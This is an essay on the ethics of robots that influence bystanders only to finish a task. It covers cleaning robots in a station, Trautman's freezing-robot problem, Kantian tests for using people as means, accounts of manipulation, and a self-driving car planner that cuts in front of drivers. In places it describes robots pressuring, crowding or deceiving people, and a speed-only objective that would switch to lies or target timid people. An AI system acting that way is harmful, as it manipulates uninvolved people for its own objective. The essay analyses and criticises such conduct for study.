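# Robots that influence people only to get a task done: manipulation and its ethical limits

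## What it means for a robot to influence someone only to finish its task

Robots that clean floors, deliver parcels or drive on public roads work among people, who are often in the way. Sometimes a robot can finish its job fastest by getting a person to step aside, slow down or clear an obstacle. A robot exerts *task-driven influence* when it changes what a person does only because the change helps it finish its assigned task. Researchers in human-robot interaction, which studies how people and robots behave around each other, have built and tested many ways for robots to do this. The moral question is what a robot may do to people just to finish a task.

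*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) reports an online experiment in which participants imagined a cleaning robot in a station hallway. A traveller in a hurry is stowing luggage in the lockers along one side, and the traveller and the bags block the robot's way. The robot is also pressed for time. It could stop and wait in silence, as cleaning robots already do when they detect an obstacle. It could ask ("Would you please clear the way for me?") or order ("Step aside!"). It could roll forward in jerks until it stood at a safe distance from the traveller, or keep going until it touched the luggage. The study also included harsher and softer strategies, such as a threat to call security and an appeal to pity for "a poor cleaner". It did not include having the robot take a detour or clean somewhere else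 first.

Waiting and detouring delay the robot. The other options shift some of the burden to the traveller, who has to interrupt a task that was going well. Even waiting silently probably puts a little pressure on a traveller who can see the robot standing there.

### Influence without the person's good

In the broad sense, a robot influences someone whenever its actions change what that person does. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence more narrowly, as shifting people's behaviour in a way that helps the robot complete its task. A new way of acting counts as influential if the person departs from their default behaviour and the robot can expect to do better than it would by acting in some ordinary way, judged by its own measure of success over the whole interaction. In the paper's running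 example, a self-driving car that needs to merge noses into the next lane so that the driver there makes room.

The narrower definition excludes many cases in which a robot changes what people do. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two models of cleaning robot among travellers at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halts directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child, and all four stop short. After a few seconds they start to walk round it, just as the robot sets off again into the mother's new path. She has to pull the child almost into a run to get by. The robot changed what four people did but, as far as anyone could tell, gained nothing from it. This is influence only in the broad sense, because Sagheb and colleagues' definition requires the change to serve the robot's task.

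The definition also applies only when the robot's success depends partly on what the person does and the person is willing to act differently in response to the robot. A robot cannot influence a traveller who would ignore it whatever it did.

The conditions don't require that the person benefit from the influence, know about it or consent to it. Sagheb and colleagues do include a "reward function" for the human in their model, a numerical score of how well things are going for that person, but it is not used to decide whether influence has occurred. In many of the methods they survey, it helps the robot predict how the person will react. Saving a driver from a crash and merely delaying one both count as influence, provided that the robot's own score goes up. In one of their cases, the car's objective is to keep a speeding driver at a safe speed, while in an experiment they rewarded the car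 simply for slowing the other driver down without a collision. It also doesn't matter whether the driver sees what the car is doing and decides to be courteous, or brakes without realising that the car moved over for that purpose.

Sagheb and colleagues write of robots "manipulating the human's behavior", by which they mean little more than steering it. The moral sense of manipulation is narrower and much more contested, and it needs a separate account. The researchers call influence "often necessary", but they also warn that cars which keep cutting in may make human drivers more aggressive. That concern is not part of the definition, which fits a robot that helps people as well as one that disregards their interests.

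### What the influence is for

Robots influence people for different purposes. A task-driven robot changes what people do because this helps it do its job better. A persuasive robot's purpose is to change the person, for instance by getting a household to use less energy. A companion robot's purpose is to maintain a relationship with its user.

The categories are defined by the purpose of the influence, so the same technique can appear in any of them. Babel and colleagues took many of their cleaning robot's strategies from the psychology of persuasion and negotiation. When the robot calls itself a poor cleaner, it makes an appeal that would also suit a companion robot. It is still a task-driven robot, because the appeal has served its purpose once the floor is clear.

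A robot's purpose determines whether its designer has to consider what is good for the person. Babel and colleagues quote a stated aim of persuasive robotics: "appropriate persuasiveness, designed to benefit people and improve interaction". Whether or not persuasive robots achieve this, a designer who accepts the aim needs some view of what would be good for the person. The designer of a cleaning robot can do the whole job without one. A clean station may benefit the traveller, as one of the scripted robots argues, but the robot would have the same reason to clear the hallway if this traveller were leaving town permanently.

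### People who never chose the robot

The traveller at the locker did not buy the robot, switch it on or ask for anything. Researchers call such a person a bystander, or an "incidentally copresent person" (InCoP). In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe bystanders as people who had not intended to engage with the robot and are not obliged to.

For a long time the field paid little attention to bystanders. In *The Forgotten in HRI*, a call for papers for a research workshop, Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) called them an "often-forgotten group" and pointed to the field's reliance on laboratory studies. Everyone in a laboratory study has agreed to meet a robot, so none of them are real bystanders. Someone who rescues or kicks a robot makes a better story than someone who steps round it, and when researchers did go outdoors, they tended to study direct and deliberate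 interactions with robots, as Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) complain in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*.

Pelikan and colleagues followed delivery robots through two English towns and collected about twelve hours of video. Customers ordered through a phone app and had little to do with the robot until it arrived. Most of the people who shared the pavement with it were not customers. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file to let it by. A window cleaner saw one coming, stopped work and made space for it, then told it to hurry up and nudged it with a foot. Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work" and argue that the robots get through only because people keep letting them pass. They add that accommodation does not imply acceptance. They also question the word "incidental", since what people are doing on the street, such as cleaning windows,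 is incidental only from the point of view of the robot's designer.

Bystanders make the moral question harder. A user has agreed to have the robot around, usually gets something in return for the inconvenience, and can often turn it off. None of this is true of the traveller at the locker, so an earlier agreement cannot justify the robot's behaviour there. The robot could instead ask when it needs help, but asking also influences people. Yu and colleagues avoided spoken requests in their robot design partly because a direct verbal prompt can create a sense of obligation in someone who had none.

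### The freezing robot problem

Engineers' main reason for letting robots impose on bystanders is the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot that always gives way stops making progress among people. Trautman (2013) explained how this happens in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis from the California Institute of Technology.

Suppose a robot has to cross a busy cafeteria. It first predicts where each person will walk, considering each one separately and ignoring any effect its own movements might have on them. These predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend, so the area each person might occupy grows on the robot's map. The robot then searches for a route that avoids all of these areas. It finds one in a sparse crowd, but in a dense crowd the areas merge until they cover the floor. No route looks safe, so the robot stops or takes a long detour. One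 robot in Trautman's trials hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

Trautman argued that better prediction, the focus of most earlier work, cannot be enough. Even if the robot had perfect foresight, so that every blob shrank to a thin line showing exactly where that person would walk, each additional person would add another line across the same floor. The planner scores a route by its length plus penalties for collisions, and as people are added to a fixed space, the score of even the best route gets worse without limit. Uncertainty can only add to the problem. Just a few people walking shoulder to shoulder will force the robot to go all the way round them, even if they would happily have let it through.

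The calculation leaves out that people make room for each other. Trautman's recordings show pedestrians walking abreast who spread apart once they notice someone coming the other way. A robot that predicts everyone's path as if the robot were absent will never count on such gaps, because they open only in response to whoever is approaching. The later paper *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the point that perfect prediction of individuals does not remove the problem. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that steers a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze. This makes freezing rarer, but the method's developers concede that they cannot eliminate it without human cooperation.

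Field evidence supports this as well. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reported 488 runs of a robot across six metres of a university cafeteria, among ordinary lunchtime crowds. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A member of the team stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, and the researchers think this probably affected the crowd, so people may have been making way partly for the escort. But every planner had the same escort, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy than any single score.

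Freezing is still a practical problem, because a robot that stops in a crowd also affects bystanders by blocking their way. At the airport, Brown and colleagues watched a robot move towards a quiet gate just before a plane disembarked there. It got stuck behind a luggage trolley in the stream of passengers and obstructed them until the cleaning supervisor came and drove it away by hand.

### The dilemma

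If robots need people's cooperation, a designer has to decide how much of it to count on. Trautman considers assuming that everybody will give way to whatever route the robot picks. A robot designed this way would not freeze, but Trautman writes that it would be "obnoxious", overaggressive and potentially dangerous. A robot may have to impose on people sometimes to be useful, but if it does so freely, it treats them as things to push aside. Pushing may also stop working after a while. When Sagheb and colleagues had people drive repeatedly alongside an assertive simulated car, the drivers gave way at first and then learned to ignore it or get around it.

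Trautman's own proposal lies between the two. The robot treats itself as one walker among many and assumes that everyone, itself included, will give way a little. It drops that assumption as it gets close to someone who is clearly not going to move. In the cafeteria this makes the dilemma much less serious, because everyone there is walking and each gives up a few centimetres and gets about as much back.

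The robot can also fail to do its part in that exchange. In another of the airport clips, a robot heads for a gap in a café queue. The people in the queue step apart to let it through, and one of them then widens the gap further. The robot wiggles on the spot, swings its wheel one way and then the other, and finally goes round the far side instead of through the gap, so a third person has to get out of its way.

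Babel and colleagues designed the locker scene so that the two goals exclude each other. Either the traveller stops loading or the robot stops cleaning, and no trade or sharing of the floor gives both what they need. The robot's designers decide in advance how hard it will press the traveller to wait. Whether that is too hard depends on when it is wrong to use a person for an end that is not theirs, and on where asking becomes manipulation.

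## When using a person is wrong, and when influence is manipulation

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that people should treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". This principle, which philosophers call the Formula of Humanity, allows people to use each other. A waiter uses customers to earn tips and the customers use the waiter to get dinner, and neither side wrongs the other. The formula forbids using a person *merely* as a means, but philosophers still disagree about what "merely" adds. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ends by allowing that there may be several overlapping concepts rather than one.

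### Turning Kant's formula into a test

Kant's example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan without intending to. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment and so cannot share its aim. Later philosophers developed one test based on whether a person could agree to how they are treated, and another based on whether they could share the aim.

Under Onora O'Neill's test of possible consent, an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot consent to the use. For O'Neill, people can consent only to what they could stop by refusing. Deception takes that power away because the deceived person doesn't know what there is to refuse. Coercion takes it away too, since a mugger will get the wallet whether or not the victim agrees. A use can pass the test even if nobody ever said yes, as long as a refusal would have stopped it. A cleaning robot leaves a traveller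 that power if it asks them to move and would wait if they said no, but takes it away if it keeps rolling until it touches their luggage.

On Christine Korsgaard's reading, the lender cannot share the borrower's end, because the borrower's lie stops the lender from choosing whether to contribute to it. In a standard counterexample, some young men lost on a mountain spot a hiker who knows the way down. Too embarrassed to ask for help, they follow in secret. The hiker never gets to choose whether to help, yet it seems odd to say that they wrong the hiker. A delivery robot that followed a brisk walker to get through a crowd would be doing much the same thing.

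O'Neill's test also forbids some acts that aren't wrong. A passer-by who gives CPR to an unconscious jogger does nothing wrong, though the jogger cannot refuse. One repair is to apply the test only when the person who uses someone also took away their power to refuse. The revised test would permit the CPR, but it would also permit assaulting a victim who had been drugged by somebody else. And it would still forbid lying to a sister-in-law to keep a birthday party secret.

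Samuel Kerstein, who has raised many of these objections, has also tried to repair end-sharing. In a more careful version, the person being used cannot share what the user immediately wants from them if it would defeat an aim of their own that they would refuse to give up. A healthy patient cannot share a surgeon's aim of removing the patient's heart, but the sister-in-law can share the aim of keeping the party secret, which may be why the lie seems innocent.

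This version wrongly condemns fair competition. Two players who each want to finish the year ranked first cannot share each other's aim, but it isn't wrong for one to beat the other fairly. The aims of the cleaning robot and the traveller in the station hallway conflict in a similar way. The player's opponent, though, at least entered the competition, while the traveller at the locker never agreed to compete.

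Kerstein eventually proposed a "reinforced hybrid account", meant to fix the problems with both tests. Papadaki (2016), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, replies that the original tests can withstand Kerstein's criticism. For robots, a more useful refinement is to consider whether the agent could reasonably believe that the person agreed freely, rather than whether that particular person did. A designer settles much of a robot's behaviour before it meets anyone, and so has to rely on reasonable beliefs about strangers. It may not be reasonable, for instance, to believe that travellers know they can ignore a robot's orders.

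Derek Parfit raised a different doubt. Suppose that treating people merely as means is using them while regarding them as mere tools, to be treated in whatever way best serves one's aims. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista this way and would do anything to the barista if it served the gangster's aims, but who today just needs to queue and buy a coffee. The gangster's attitude is vile, but buying the coffee is not wrong.

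Like Parfit's gangster, a robot that only minimises the time to finish its task is polite for as long as politeness works. Parfit argues that each polite act may be all right, and that seems correct. But the gangster is one person, while the same software may run in hundreds of robots that meet people of every temperament. The designer therefore has to consider what the robot would do when politeness fails, even if every encounter so far has been harmless.

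### Obstacles and tools

These tests apply only when someone is using a person, and a robot that is trying to clear the floor may not be doing that. Suppose an usher at a concert sees a small child about to fall through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator aside to get there. The usher does something to the spectator for the sake of an end, but the spectator is just in the way. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, therefore say that an agent uses people only if the agent intends their presence or participation to help bring the end about.

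If that is right, Kant's ban on using people merely as means does not cover people whom a robot treats as obstacles. But shoving them can still be wrong. Kant thought one person can wrong another through contempt without using them, and an usher who pushed a spectator aside to reach a better seat would plainly be doing wrong.

Warren Quinn gave the contrast some moral weight of its own. The *doctrine of double effect* is the idea that it is harder to justify harming someone as a means to a good end than causing the same harm as a side effect. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) based the distinction on how the agent involves people. In *direct* agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they come to harm through it. In *indirect* agency, the agent either has no such plan for them or has one that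 does not contribute to their harm. Quinn allowed direct agency but required a larger benefit to offset it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*.

Quinn also divided direct agency into cases where the agent removes an obstacle that a person presents and cases where the agent profits from the person's presence. Quinn thought profiting was harder to justify. Quinn objected to direct agency in general because of its "presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes", and this presumption is plainest when the agent has something to gain from the victim's presence. An agent who removes an obstacle would have been just as well off if the victim had not been there.

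Jonathan Quong later used the contrast to argue that people may kill an innocent person who threatens their lives but may not use a bystander as a tool for survival. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) accepts that this is plausible at first sight but argues that it is not enough to explain why killing such threats is permissible.

These arguments are about death and serious harm, but a traveller who steps aside loses only a few seconds. The same contrast is still useful for such small losses if one asks whether the task would go at least as well if the person were absent.

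A cleaning robot that says "please step aside" to a traveller is treating the traveller as an obstacle, because it could clean the whole floor if the traveller and the bags weren't in the hallway. A delivery robot without an arm that says "please press the lift button" is treating the person it asks as a tool, because without that person it would be stuck in front of a closed door. The wording of a request doesn't always show whether the robot is treating someone as an obstacle or a tool. If a robot asks a traveller to move a suitcase that somebody else has left behind, it is treating that traveller as a tool, although the aim is still a clear floor.

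A spoken request to step aside, however, depends on the traveller's hearing, understanding and legs, so in a sense it enlists the traveller's participation, while a push does not. By Scanlon's standard, asking might then count as using the traveller and pushing might not, yet asking is obviously the better way to treat someone. So using a person can't be wrong in itself. The question about absence shows where the robot's advantage lies. A robot with an obstacle in front of it does just as well by finding a way round, whereas a robot that needs a tool does better by finding people and keeping them there.

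A robot can treat someone as a tool without doing wrong. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) describes a person who asks a wealthy uncle to run out into the rain and roll up the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. The request involved the uncle in the asker's purpose and led to his death, but nobody would blame the asker. Quinn could explain this by the view that direct agency makes an act worse only if the act already violates a right. Asking someone to roll up a window violates no right, and neither does a robot asking someone to press a lift button.

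McMahan was not satisfied, because an heir might make the same request hoping that lightning would strike the person he asked. That request violates no right either, and it is clearly worse. So a request that looks harmless can be objectionable because of what the asker wants.

It is also possible to wrong an obstacle. In an example from Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and finds Sam sitting nearby. Jack would feel awkward with Sam there, so he invents a story about music at a coffeehouse and Sam leaves. Jack would have done at least as well if Sam had never come in. He still wrongs Sam, if only mildly, by lying to get him out of the way. (Sam then dies in a road accident, which Fischer and colleagues use to argue that Quinn's definition of direct agency covers people it was never meant for.)

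### A crowded corridor

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) offers a test that works the same way whether a person is an obstacle or a tool. Hooker treats a decision as an *action plan* with built-in conditions, such as "cross the street if the bus stop is on the other side and no cars are coming". Under this test, it is wrong to adopt a plan that one must rationally believe is inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car they haven't seen is permissible, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if the road was clear.

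Interference can also respect autonomy if the other person implicitly consents to it. Hooker sets two conditions for this consent. It must be irrational not to believe that the person intends to interfere with the same plan in the same circumstances, and giving the consent must be a coherent plan. In Hooker's example, a homeowner can tie up a burglar who is wrecking the house without violating the burglar's autonomy, if the owner has to believe that the burglar would do the same with the roles reversed. Hooker adds that tying up the burglar might still be wrong for other reasons.

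In a busy corridor, a robot might move into the gap ahead of a walker, who then has to shorten a stride. The walker probably planned to keep straight on unless somebody needed the space. If so, the robot hasn't interfered with that plan. Even if it has, people do this to each other in corridors all the time, and the walker would very likely have taken the same gap, which amounts to implied consent.

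Barging is different. Hooker's first condition seems to allow a robot to barge back at people who barge. The second probably does not, because Hooker also requires that a person's reasons for acting would still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted on them. If everybody in a hurry barged, the corridor would jam and nobody would save time. A plan to barge to save time is therefore incoherent, and so is consent to it.

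The harder problem is what counts as "the same circumstances" when one party is a machine. A walker who takes a gap usually gives one up a moment later and also risks being hurt in a collision, while a robot need not do either. People who would squeeze against the wall for a hospital porter might not do it for a floor-polishing robot, so what walkers accept from each other is only rough evidence of what they would accept from a robot.

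People can't avoid influencing each other, but that doesn't excuse manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a subway car so crowded that some bumping is inevitable. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Jones can't justify this by pointing out that passengers were bound to bump into each other anyway.

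### Rival accounts of manipulation

Jones used force, which is easier to recognise than manipulation. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion, but philosophers disagree about what else defines it. In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. All three have trouble accounting for some ordinary behaviour.

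One example will help with all of them. Suppose a cleaning robot has a list of actions it can take when someone is in the way, and a record of how quickly each has gotten people to move. It always picks the fastest, and its software doesn't represent why people moved.

Subliminal advertising would be a clear case of bypassing reason if it worked the way people imagine. Very little real manipulation bypasses reason, though. A friend who lays on the guilt leaves the other person able to think. If the account is loosened to count any non-rational influence, it also covers dressing up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer hardly any rational basis for judging what the applicant is like from day to day. On the strict version, the cleaning robot manipulates a traveller if it lurches forward and the traveller jumps back without thinking, but not if it says "excuse me". The robot's record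 contains only the times, so it would switch from either method to the other to save half a second.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have a more promising version, on which "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are counterexamples, because they can be manipulative but are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't hiding that either. Most travellers who see a robot rolling down a hallway can guess that it is trying to get past, but they may not know how it is influencing them. If it speaks in a childlike voice because that voice clears the hallway sooner, few travellers will realise that this is the reason.

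The trickery account, which Noggle defended in 1996, extends the idea of deception. A manipulator may give someone a false belief, as a liar does, but may also make them feel guilt that is out of proportion or fix their attention on something that hardly matters. Iago does all of this to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. Emotional blackmail is hard for this account to explain, because a person who threatens to sulk may be sincere, and the target may understand the situation perfectly.

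Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. Some say manipulators must produce what they themselves regard as a mistake. On that view the cleaning robot cannot trick anyone, because it has no view about which beliefs are false or how much guilt is too much. Others say it is enough that the person is actually mistaken, so the robot can trick people, for example by sounding as if it will suffer if they don't move.

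Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King thought of manipulation as pressure. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is neither forced nor convinced, but takes the drug because saying no is awkward. Pure misdirection is a counterexample, because a conjuror manipulates the audience without pressuring it, and most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. The account also covers too much, because even a robot waiting silently in a hallway puts a little pressure on people. Joel Rudinow narrowed it to pressure that plays on a supposed weakness. The cleaning robot does not look for weaknesses, but if it can tell people apart, and timid people move soonest when it crowds them, it will learn to crowd timid people.

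Several philosophers have tried to explain why trickery and pressure both count as manipulation, but the question remains open. Noggle's recent *Mistake Account* treats both as ways of getting someone to make a mistake, which in the case of pressure is acting against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition will work, and that people call an influence manipulative when it resembles operating a mechanism.

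Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits the cleaning robot best. According to Klenk, manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without regard for whether it reveals reasons for the target to do what they want. They need not want to deceive anyone or exploit a weakness. A robot designed to choose its method by speed alone also disregards whether the method reveals such reasons.

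But the robot has the same indifference when it behaves well. Suppose "excuse me, I need to clean there" turns out to be the fastest option. The traveller hears a true reason, weighs it and moves. It would be as strange to call that manipulation as to accuse a station porter of it for shouting "mind your backs" without thinking about anybody's reasons. The porter would presumably not switch to a lie if lies worked faster, though, and the robot would. Klenk has identified something wrong with how the robot chooses, which is a reason to change the design. Whether it has manipulated this traveller depends on what it did, and the accounts based on trickery and pressure are more useful for judging that.

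Manipulation is not always wrong. Most philosophers think there is a moral reason against it that other reasons can outweigh, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Some add that in certain settings, such as a feint in sport, there is no reason against it at all. Finishing a floor two minutes early gives a robot very little reason to manipulate anyone, so even mild manipulation is hard to excuse.

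### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

Many of these definitions mention what the manipulator intends, believes or disregards. One might object that a robot does none of these things, so it cannot manipulate a traveller any more than a wet-floor sign can.

One reply is that somebody chose the robot's objective. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, report that most machine ethicists and policymakers hold a system's designers or deployers morally responsible for what it does. Klenk's account fits these people well. A designer who rewards a robot for getting past people quickly, without asking how it does so, has disregarded whether it gives those people any reasons. This reply is weaker if a learning robot finds a trick that nobody had in mind. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that legal tests of intent may break down when a system is unpredictable.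 Negligence is easier to establish, since people can be negligent about what they failed to foresee.

Others look at how the system works. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues quote a definition by Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The definition does not require an inner life. A self-driving car meets it if the car moves over because it predicts that another driver will brake. The airport robot that stopped in front of a mother and child apparently does not, because nothing suggests that it took them into account when planning.

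Hooker sets a stricter standard, under which people can reasonably treat a robot as an agent with reasons if it can routinely explain why it acts as it does. In Hooker's example, a household robot leaves the dishes and, when its owner asks why, says that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic told it to avoid water. A robot that only picks the fastest item on a list doesn't meet this standard, though it might still have intentions in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

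The objection also assumes that this sort of conduct is wrong because of the intentions behind it, and there are doubts about that even for human beings. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers the attitude that Quinn found offensive, seeing people as existing for one's own purposes. Suppose a surgeon has this attitude and would happily kill one patient to get organs for five others. The surgeon holds back, but only to impress a senior colleague who would disapprove of the killing. The attitude helps to explain the decision, yet the decision is still right. Reibetanz concludes that such attitudes are evidence of a person's character but a poor guide to whether an act is wrong. If so, a robot's lack of attitudes cannot show that what it does is permissible.

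Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, goes further and argues that the wrong of harming someone as a means lies in how the harm is connected to the benefit, whatever anyone intends. In one case, a man called Alastair is about to push someone in front of a trolley to save five others, and you could shout a warning. Nye thinks it would be wrong to keep quiet, and that it would make no difference if Alastair were "a humanoid robot, a giant Roomba, or even a moving steel rod". A fatal push is far more serious than a blocked locker, and Nye's case still involves a person who chooses to keep quiet. But an operator who knows what a robot does to people and leaves it running is in much the same position as that person.

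Some readers will still want to reserve the word "manipulation" for beings with minds, and they lose little by doing so. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature of the influence that made people suspicious and asking whether that feature is a problem. A robot's influence can have most of these features even if the robot has no mind.

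### Four questions for every case

SHAPE is a list of such features. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues take influence to be acceptable unless something makes it wrong, and they group the things that might do so under five headings:

- *Secrecy*: the person is not fully aware of the intention behind the influence or of the means.
- *Harm*: the influence injures the person or leaves them worse off.
- *Agency*: it removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, goes ahead without consent, bypasses reason, or is too hard to resist.
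- *Privacy*: it relies on a misuse of personal information or on mass surveillance.
- *Exogeneity*: it puts somebody else's interests ahead of those of the person influenced, or gives one group power over another.

Many of Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues' examples are about recommender systems and language models, so the list needs some adjusting for a robot in a hallway. Privacy will often matter less there, though it would matter a great deal if the robot recognised faces and remembered who gives in. Exogeneity applies to nearly all task-driven influence, which by definition serves somebody else's task, so it cannot be used to distinguish a polite request from a shove. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also mostly decline to say where acceptable influence ends. Four narrower questions are more useful for judging robots that influence people only to finish a task.

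1. Is the person an obstacle or a tool? If the task would go at least as well without them, they are an obstacle, and the robot could often go round. If the robot needs them there, it has a reason to seek people out, and its designer has more to justify.
2. Is the influence open? The person should be able to tell what the robot is trying to achieve and how it is trying to get them to help.
3. Could the person refuse at little cost? This is O'Neill's test with a price attached. It depends on what the robot does after a no, and also on what the person has good reason to think it will do.
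4. Who bears the cost? Somebody loses time, effort or safety, and it may be the operator, the customer or a stranger who gets nothing in return.

"Please step aside" is fairly easy to defend if the robot then waits. The traveller is an obstacle, the aim is obvious, and refusing causes a moment of awkwardness. "Please press the lift button" is just as open and easier to refuse, because the person can walk on. One press also takes very little effort. But a robot without an arm needs that press every time it takes the lift, so its operator has saved the price of an arm by relying on whoever is in the lobby.

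## A car that moves into a driver's lane so that the driver gives way

A driver who needs to change lanes in heavy traffic often starts to move over before there is room, and somebody in the next lane brakes. Self-driving software traditionally avoided this by predicting where other cars would go and staying out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this made the cars defensive and hard for other drivers to read. They designed a planner that predicts how drivers will react to the car and uses those reactions.

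When the car merges, the driver in the next lane is an obstacle, because the car would merge at least as easily if the lane were empty. The driver also has a strong reason to give way, whatever they think of the car, because they could crash if they don't.

### How the car chooses a move

The method begins with a model of what drivers want. The model is a *reward function*, a formula that scores how well a drive is going by adding up features such as speed and distance from other cars, each with its own weight. To find the weights, Sadigh (2017), in the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, recorded driving in a simulator. A program then searched for weights under which the recorded driving would be close to the best available choice. Engineers call this technique inverse reinforcement learning.

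The car then considers a plan for the next short stretch of road, such as drifting left at its current speed. It uses the learned reward function to predict the driver's best response. It adjusts the plan, predicts the response again, and settles on the plan that best serves the car's own objective given the driver's predicted response.

Let $x$ be the current position and speed of both cars, $r$ the robot car's plan and $d$ what the driver does. $C$ is the total score for the car and $D$ the total score for the driver. Then:

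$$d^*(x, r) = \arg\max_{d}\; D(x, r, d)$$

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; C\big(x, r, d^*(x, r)\big)$$

In the first line, the car predicts that the driver will respond to its plan in whatever way is best for the driver. In the second, the car picks the plan that is best for itself, given that response. The optimisation is nested because the car has to solve the driver's problem for each plan before it can score that plan.

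To improve a plan, the car needs to know how its score changes as the plan changes:

$$\frac{dC}{dr} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial r} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d^*}{\partial r}$$

The term $\partial C/\partial r$ is what the car gains directly, for instance by going faster. The rest is what it gains from the driver's response. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles assumes that this part is zero. Here the car calculates it and uses it to choose its actions, so its influence on the driver is about as deliberate as a machine's can be. The driver's score $D$ appears only in the prediction. Unless somebody adds it to $C$, the car gives no weight to making the plan easier on the driver.

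In a fuller model, the car and the driver would each plan around the other's plans. Sadigh rejected it because it takes too long to compute and because people don't solve games in their heads while driving. The simpler version is a leader-follower, or *Stackelberg*, game, in which the driver treats the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. This leaves out the possibility that the driver will hold their speed to make the car give way. The real car replans after every step, so it can still give way if the driver doesn't brake.

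### What the car came up with

Nobody programmed particular manoeuvres into the car. When Sadigh and colleagues wanted it to slow a driver down, it merged in front of them. To get a driver into another lane, it straddled two lanes, leaving only the third free. At an intersection it backed up slightly, and the driver went first. A human driver would probably take this as a courtesy, but the planner does not represent courtesy or even signalling.

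In these cases, however, the researchers specified the effect the car should have. They started with a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions, then added a term for the effect, such as a penalty that grew with the square of the human driver's speed. The car determined only how to produce that effect. Sadigh and colleagues also report a simpler result that is more troubling for task-driven influence: the car merged in front of people just to reach its own goal faster.

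Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove alongside the car in a two-dimensional simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition the car had only the ordinary reward, and in the experimental condition it also had the extra term. People drove more slowly when the car was rewarded for slowing them down (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). They moved further left or right when it was rewarded for shifting them (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001), and more of them went first at the intersection when it was rewarded for letting them through (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

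These statistics show that the effects were reliable, but not how many seconds anyone lost. The data came from ten people in a simple simulator, with one human driver on the road at a time. Sadigh lists both limits and adds that real people only roughly matched the model's predictions. They still moved as intended, so a crude model of drivers is apparently enough to influence how they drive.

### Counting the driver's time

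The planner leaves out the time that the driver loses. Suppose the car would lose 6 seconds by waiting for a gap but only 1 second by cutting in. A driver who brakes to let it in loses *h* seconds. The driver could refuse to brake, but a crash would be far worse than losing a few seconds, so the car predicts that the driver will yield.

| | Car loses | Driver loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 6 |
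| Cut in, *h* = 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cut in, *h* = 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Suppose a car would lose 1 second by cutting in front of a driver and 6 seconds by waiting. If it counts only its own time, it cuts in whenever it expects the driver to brake, even if the driver would lose a full minute. If it counts the driver's time equally, it cuts in when the driver would lose 2 seconds, because the total loss of 3 seconds is less than 6, and waits when the driver would lose 6, because the total would be 7.

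Designers could also choose something in between. If the car multiplies the driver's loss, *h*, by a weight *w*, it cuts in whenever 1 + *wh* is less than 6. With equal weight, it cuts in only if the driver would lose less than 5 seconds. With half weight, the limit is 10 seconds, so the car would cut in at *h* = 6 even though the two would lose less time in total if it waited.

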